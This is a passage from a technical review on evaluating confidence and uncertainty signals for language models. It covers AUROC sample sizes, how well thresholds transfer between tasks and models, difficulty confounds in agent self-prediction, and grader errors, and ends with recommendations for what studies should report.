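Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. These definitions are adapted from the medical terms in *Accuracy of Diabetic Retinopathy Staging with a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. Medical researchers use the formula to check whether a sample is large enough, as in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure.

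The table applies it to a signal with an AUROC of 0.65.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 5 | 0.111 | 0.43–0.87 |
| 475 | 25 | 0.051 | 0.55–0.75 |
| 4,750 | 25 | 0.049 | 0.55–0.75 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.59–0.71 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.60–0.70 |

A model with 95% accuracy makes 25 errors on 500 questions, which leaves an interval for the signal's performance that runs from nearly useless to fairly good. Ten times as many right answers would hardly narrow it, because the small number of errors limits precision. Getting 100 errors requires 500 questions at 80% accuracy and 2,000 at 95%. At GPT-6 Sol's error rate on the Spanish exam questions, it would require about 17,000.

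Harder questions produce errors faster, but a signal that catches those errors could still miss slips in routine questions.

Small samples also make the best-scoring signal look better than it is. Suppose five signals all have a true AUROC of 0.65, and an operator measures each on 25 errors. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the five measured AUROCs would be 0.71 on average. To guard against this, the operator measures the chosen signal on the second half of the questions, which were not used to choose it.

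To compare two signals, an operator can resample the questions with replacement a few thousand times and calculate the difference in AUROC each time. The operator must score both signals on the same resampled questions, because the signals are often wrong about the same answers. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown which signal is better.

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes independent observations. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, it may understate uncertainty when several observations come from one patient. The same problem arises with several runs of one question or several steps of one agent's task, so the operator should resample whole questions or tasks instead of single answers.

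### A threshold belongs to one model and one task

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested Jev, a closed model that returns a probability for each answer option without writing any text. On one set of questions, 3.9% of the 848 answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong. On a smaller set, 38.1% of such answers were wrong. The second figure comes from only 21 answers, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (21% to 59%) is far above 3.9%.

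Much of the difference comes from accuracy, which was 85% on the first set and 40% on the second. If the threshold had been as selective for right answers on the second set as on the first, about 26% of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. The rest of the difference could come from a weaker signal or from chance.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds carry over for 19 uncertainty estimation methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 500 questions to set thresholds meant to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the average gap between the intended and actual shares, in percentage points, for three of the methods.

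| Method | Model | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Llama 3 8B | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Stated confidence | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| P(True) | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 9 | 26 |
| P(True) | GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Semantic entropy was one of only three methods whose thresholds held up well throughout. Yet even if a threshold always catches 80% of wrong answers and accepts 80% of right ones, 1.3% of the accepted answers will be wrong when the model is 95% accurate, and 14% when it is 60% accurate.

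Thresholds don't carry over between models either. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 models like Jev the same 1,273 questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the share that was wrong ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash, with GPT-6 Luna at 2.7%. Accuracy doesn't explain all of this variation. The least accurate model, Kev 4B, had an error rate of only 3.0% on those answers, but it reached 0.90 on just 16% of the questions.

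Other results are more encouraging. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the error rate broadly near its target on another. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds set on a random half of a dataset came within 1.2 percentage points of the target abstention rate on the other half. That is an easier test, because both halves come from the same source and the abstention rate doesn't measure how many accepted answers are wrong.

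A threshold certified on one task can exceed its target error rate on another. Saeed and colleagues set a target of 10% and tested small open-weight models on questions that differed from those used for certification. When the signal was the highest option probability, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. When the signal was trained to predict errors, it exceeded the target in 3 to 5.

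A threshold can also go out of date on the same task. Freyer and colleagues ran each question three times, and Jev's probability for its chosen answer stayed the same on only 45% of them. The changes averaged only about 0.014, but an answer near the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next. Companies may also update a model without notice, so an operator should keep the marked questions and repeat the test from time to time.

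### Difficulty can pass for self-knowledge

Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 questions right in contract law and 25 of 50 in tax law. It gives high confidence to every contract answer and low confidence to every tax answer. The AUROC of its confidence is ½(1 + 45/70 − 5/30) = 0.74, although within each subject its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The operator could get the same ranking by sorting the answers by subject, with contract law first.

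Mixing datasets has this effect in practice. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares pooled all ten of their datasets, Jev's AUROC was 0.82, but it ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 on the individual datasets. They warn that the pooled figure overstates Jev's performance, because the model's probabilities partly reflect which dataset a question came from.

Questions within a dataset also differ in difficulty. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight reasoning models mathematics and science questions and sampled many answers to each. One of their best-performing signals used the gap between the scores of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Its AUROC was 0.80 over all pairs of right and wrong answers, but only 0.58 when both answers were to the same question. This weakness doesn't show in the pooled figure because, on average, 99%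 of the pairs compared answers to different questions.

The same distinction matters for agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B attempt simulated household tasks several times each and state, at every step, its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. Hathidara then calculated AUROC in several ways. Pooled AUROC compares steps from any successful attempt with steps from any failed one. Between-task AUROC replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.

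The table gives results for the first three steps. The last column covers four versions of a training method that rewards the agent for stating confidence close to the eventual outcome.

| Comparison | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Before training, the agent was good at telling which tasks it would solve but much worse at telling which attempt at a task would succeed. Training raised the figure pooled across tasks but didn't detectably improve how well the agent ranked attempts at the same task. The within-task results are uncertain because only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures. In a second environment, training improved within-task ranking early on, but Hathidara couldn't rule out that this came from the agent stating its confidence more often.

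An agent's confidence can also look informative because of when it is recorded. Over all steps, the untrained agent's confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.740, but a rule that scored steps only by how early they came reached 0.817, because successful and failed attempts differed in length. Over the first three steps, the same rule was at chance. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step removes the effects of both task and timing, and it lowered the agent's AUROC to 0.633.

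The right measure depends on the decision the signal will inform. An operator deciding whether to give each task to an agent or a person can use a signal that only ranks tasks. An operator choosing the best of several attempts, or deciding whether to abandon one and start again, needs a signal that separates better attempts from worse ones at the same task. Testing for this requires several attempts at each task. Hathidara studied small open-weight agents, and a frontier agent might be better at judging its own attempts.

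### Marking errors distort the comparison

A program or another language model usually grades the answers, and its mistakes matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose a model gets 475 of 500 questions right, and the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the right answers at random. Those 10 are only 2% of the right answers, but they are 29% of the 35 answers marked wrong. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then measure 0.71, one with 0.65 would measure 0.61, and a useless signal would stay at 0.50. Random grading errors therefore lower the measured AUROC of good signals most and make the differences between signals look smaller than they are.

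Real marking errors aren't random. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compares human marks with automated graders' marks for four small open-weight models and seven signals. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, stated confidence was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.92 by human marks. The graders that agreed best with people lowered that AUROC by 0.11 on average, and those with middling agreement lowered it by 0.22. The worst signal's AUROC fell by no more than 0.07. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the poorest graders raised the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.67 to about 0.96, moving it from last place to near the top.

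One cause is answer length, which can affect both the grader and the signal, as Cacioli found with a program that wrongly rejected long answers. A grader's overall agreement with people is therefore not enough to validate it. Ilia and Aziz found that graders that agreed with people to a similar degree could rank the signals quite differently, and they recommend checking whether a grader's rankings match those based on human marks. Only 14 of the 61 papers they reviewed that used automated marking had checked it against people.

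On a frontier model, a person can review every answer the grader marked wrong, because there are few of them. To find wrong answers that the grader accepted, the person should also review a random sample of those marked right. If they review only the low-confidence answers, all the errors they find will have low confidence, and the signal will look better than it is.

### What studies of open-weight models should report

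Studies of open-weight models would be more useful to people who rely on frontier models if they reported accuracy and the number of errors alongside AUROC for every model and task. Without accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a low AUROC comes from lucky guesses or a poor signal, or estimate how much coverage the signal would allow. For the same reason, readers need to know the question format, including the number of options and whether the model could decline to answer.

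Studies should test models from several families and report results separately for each, because an average over three sizes of Qwen may describe only Qwen. They should report which signals need token probabilities or internal states, and how well the best text-only signal performed, since customers of a closed model may be able to use only text-only signals.

Where they have access, researchers should test at least one frontier model on the same questions and rank the methods again on that model, as Kumar and colleagues advise. The questions must be hard enough that the model makes a useful number of errors. The study should also report the model's version, its reasoning setting and the test dates. If researchers publish the mark and confidence for each answer, as Freyer and colleagues did, readers can try other thresholds and calculate AUROC for the kinds of question they care about.
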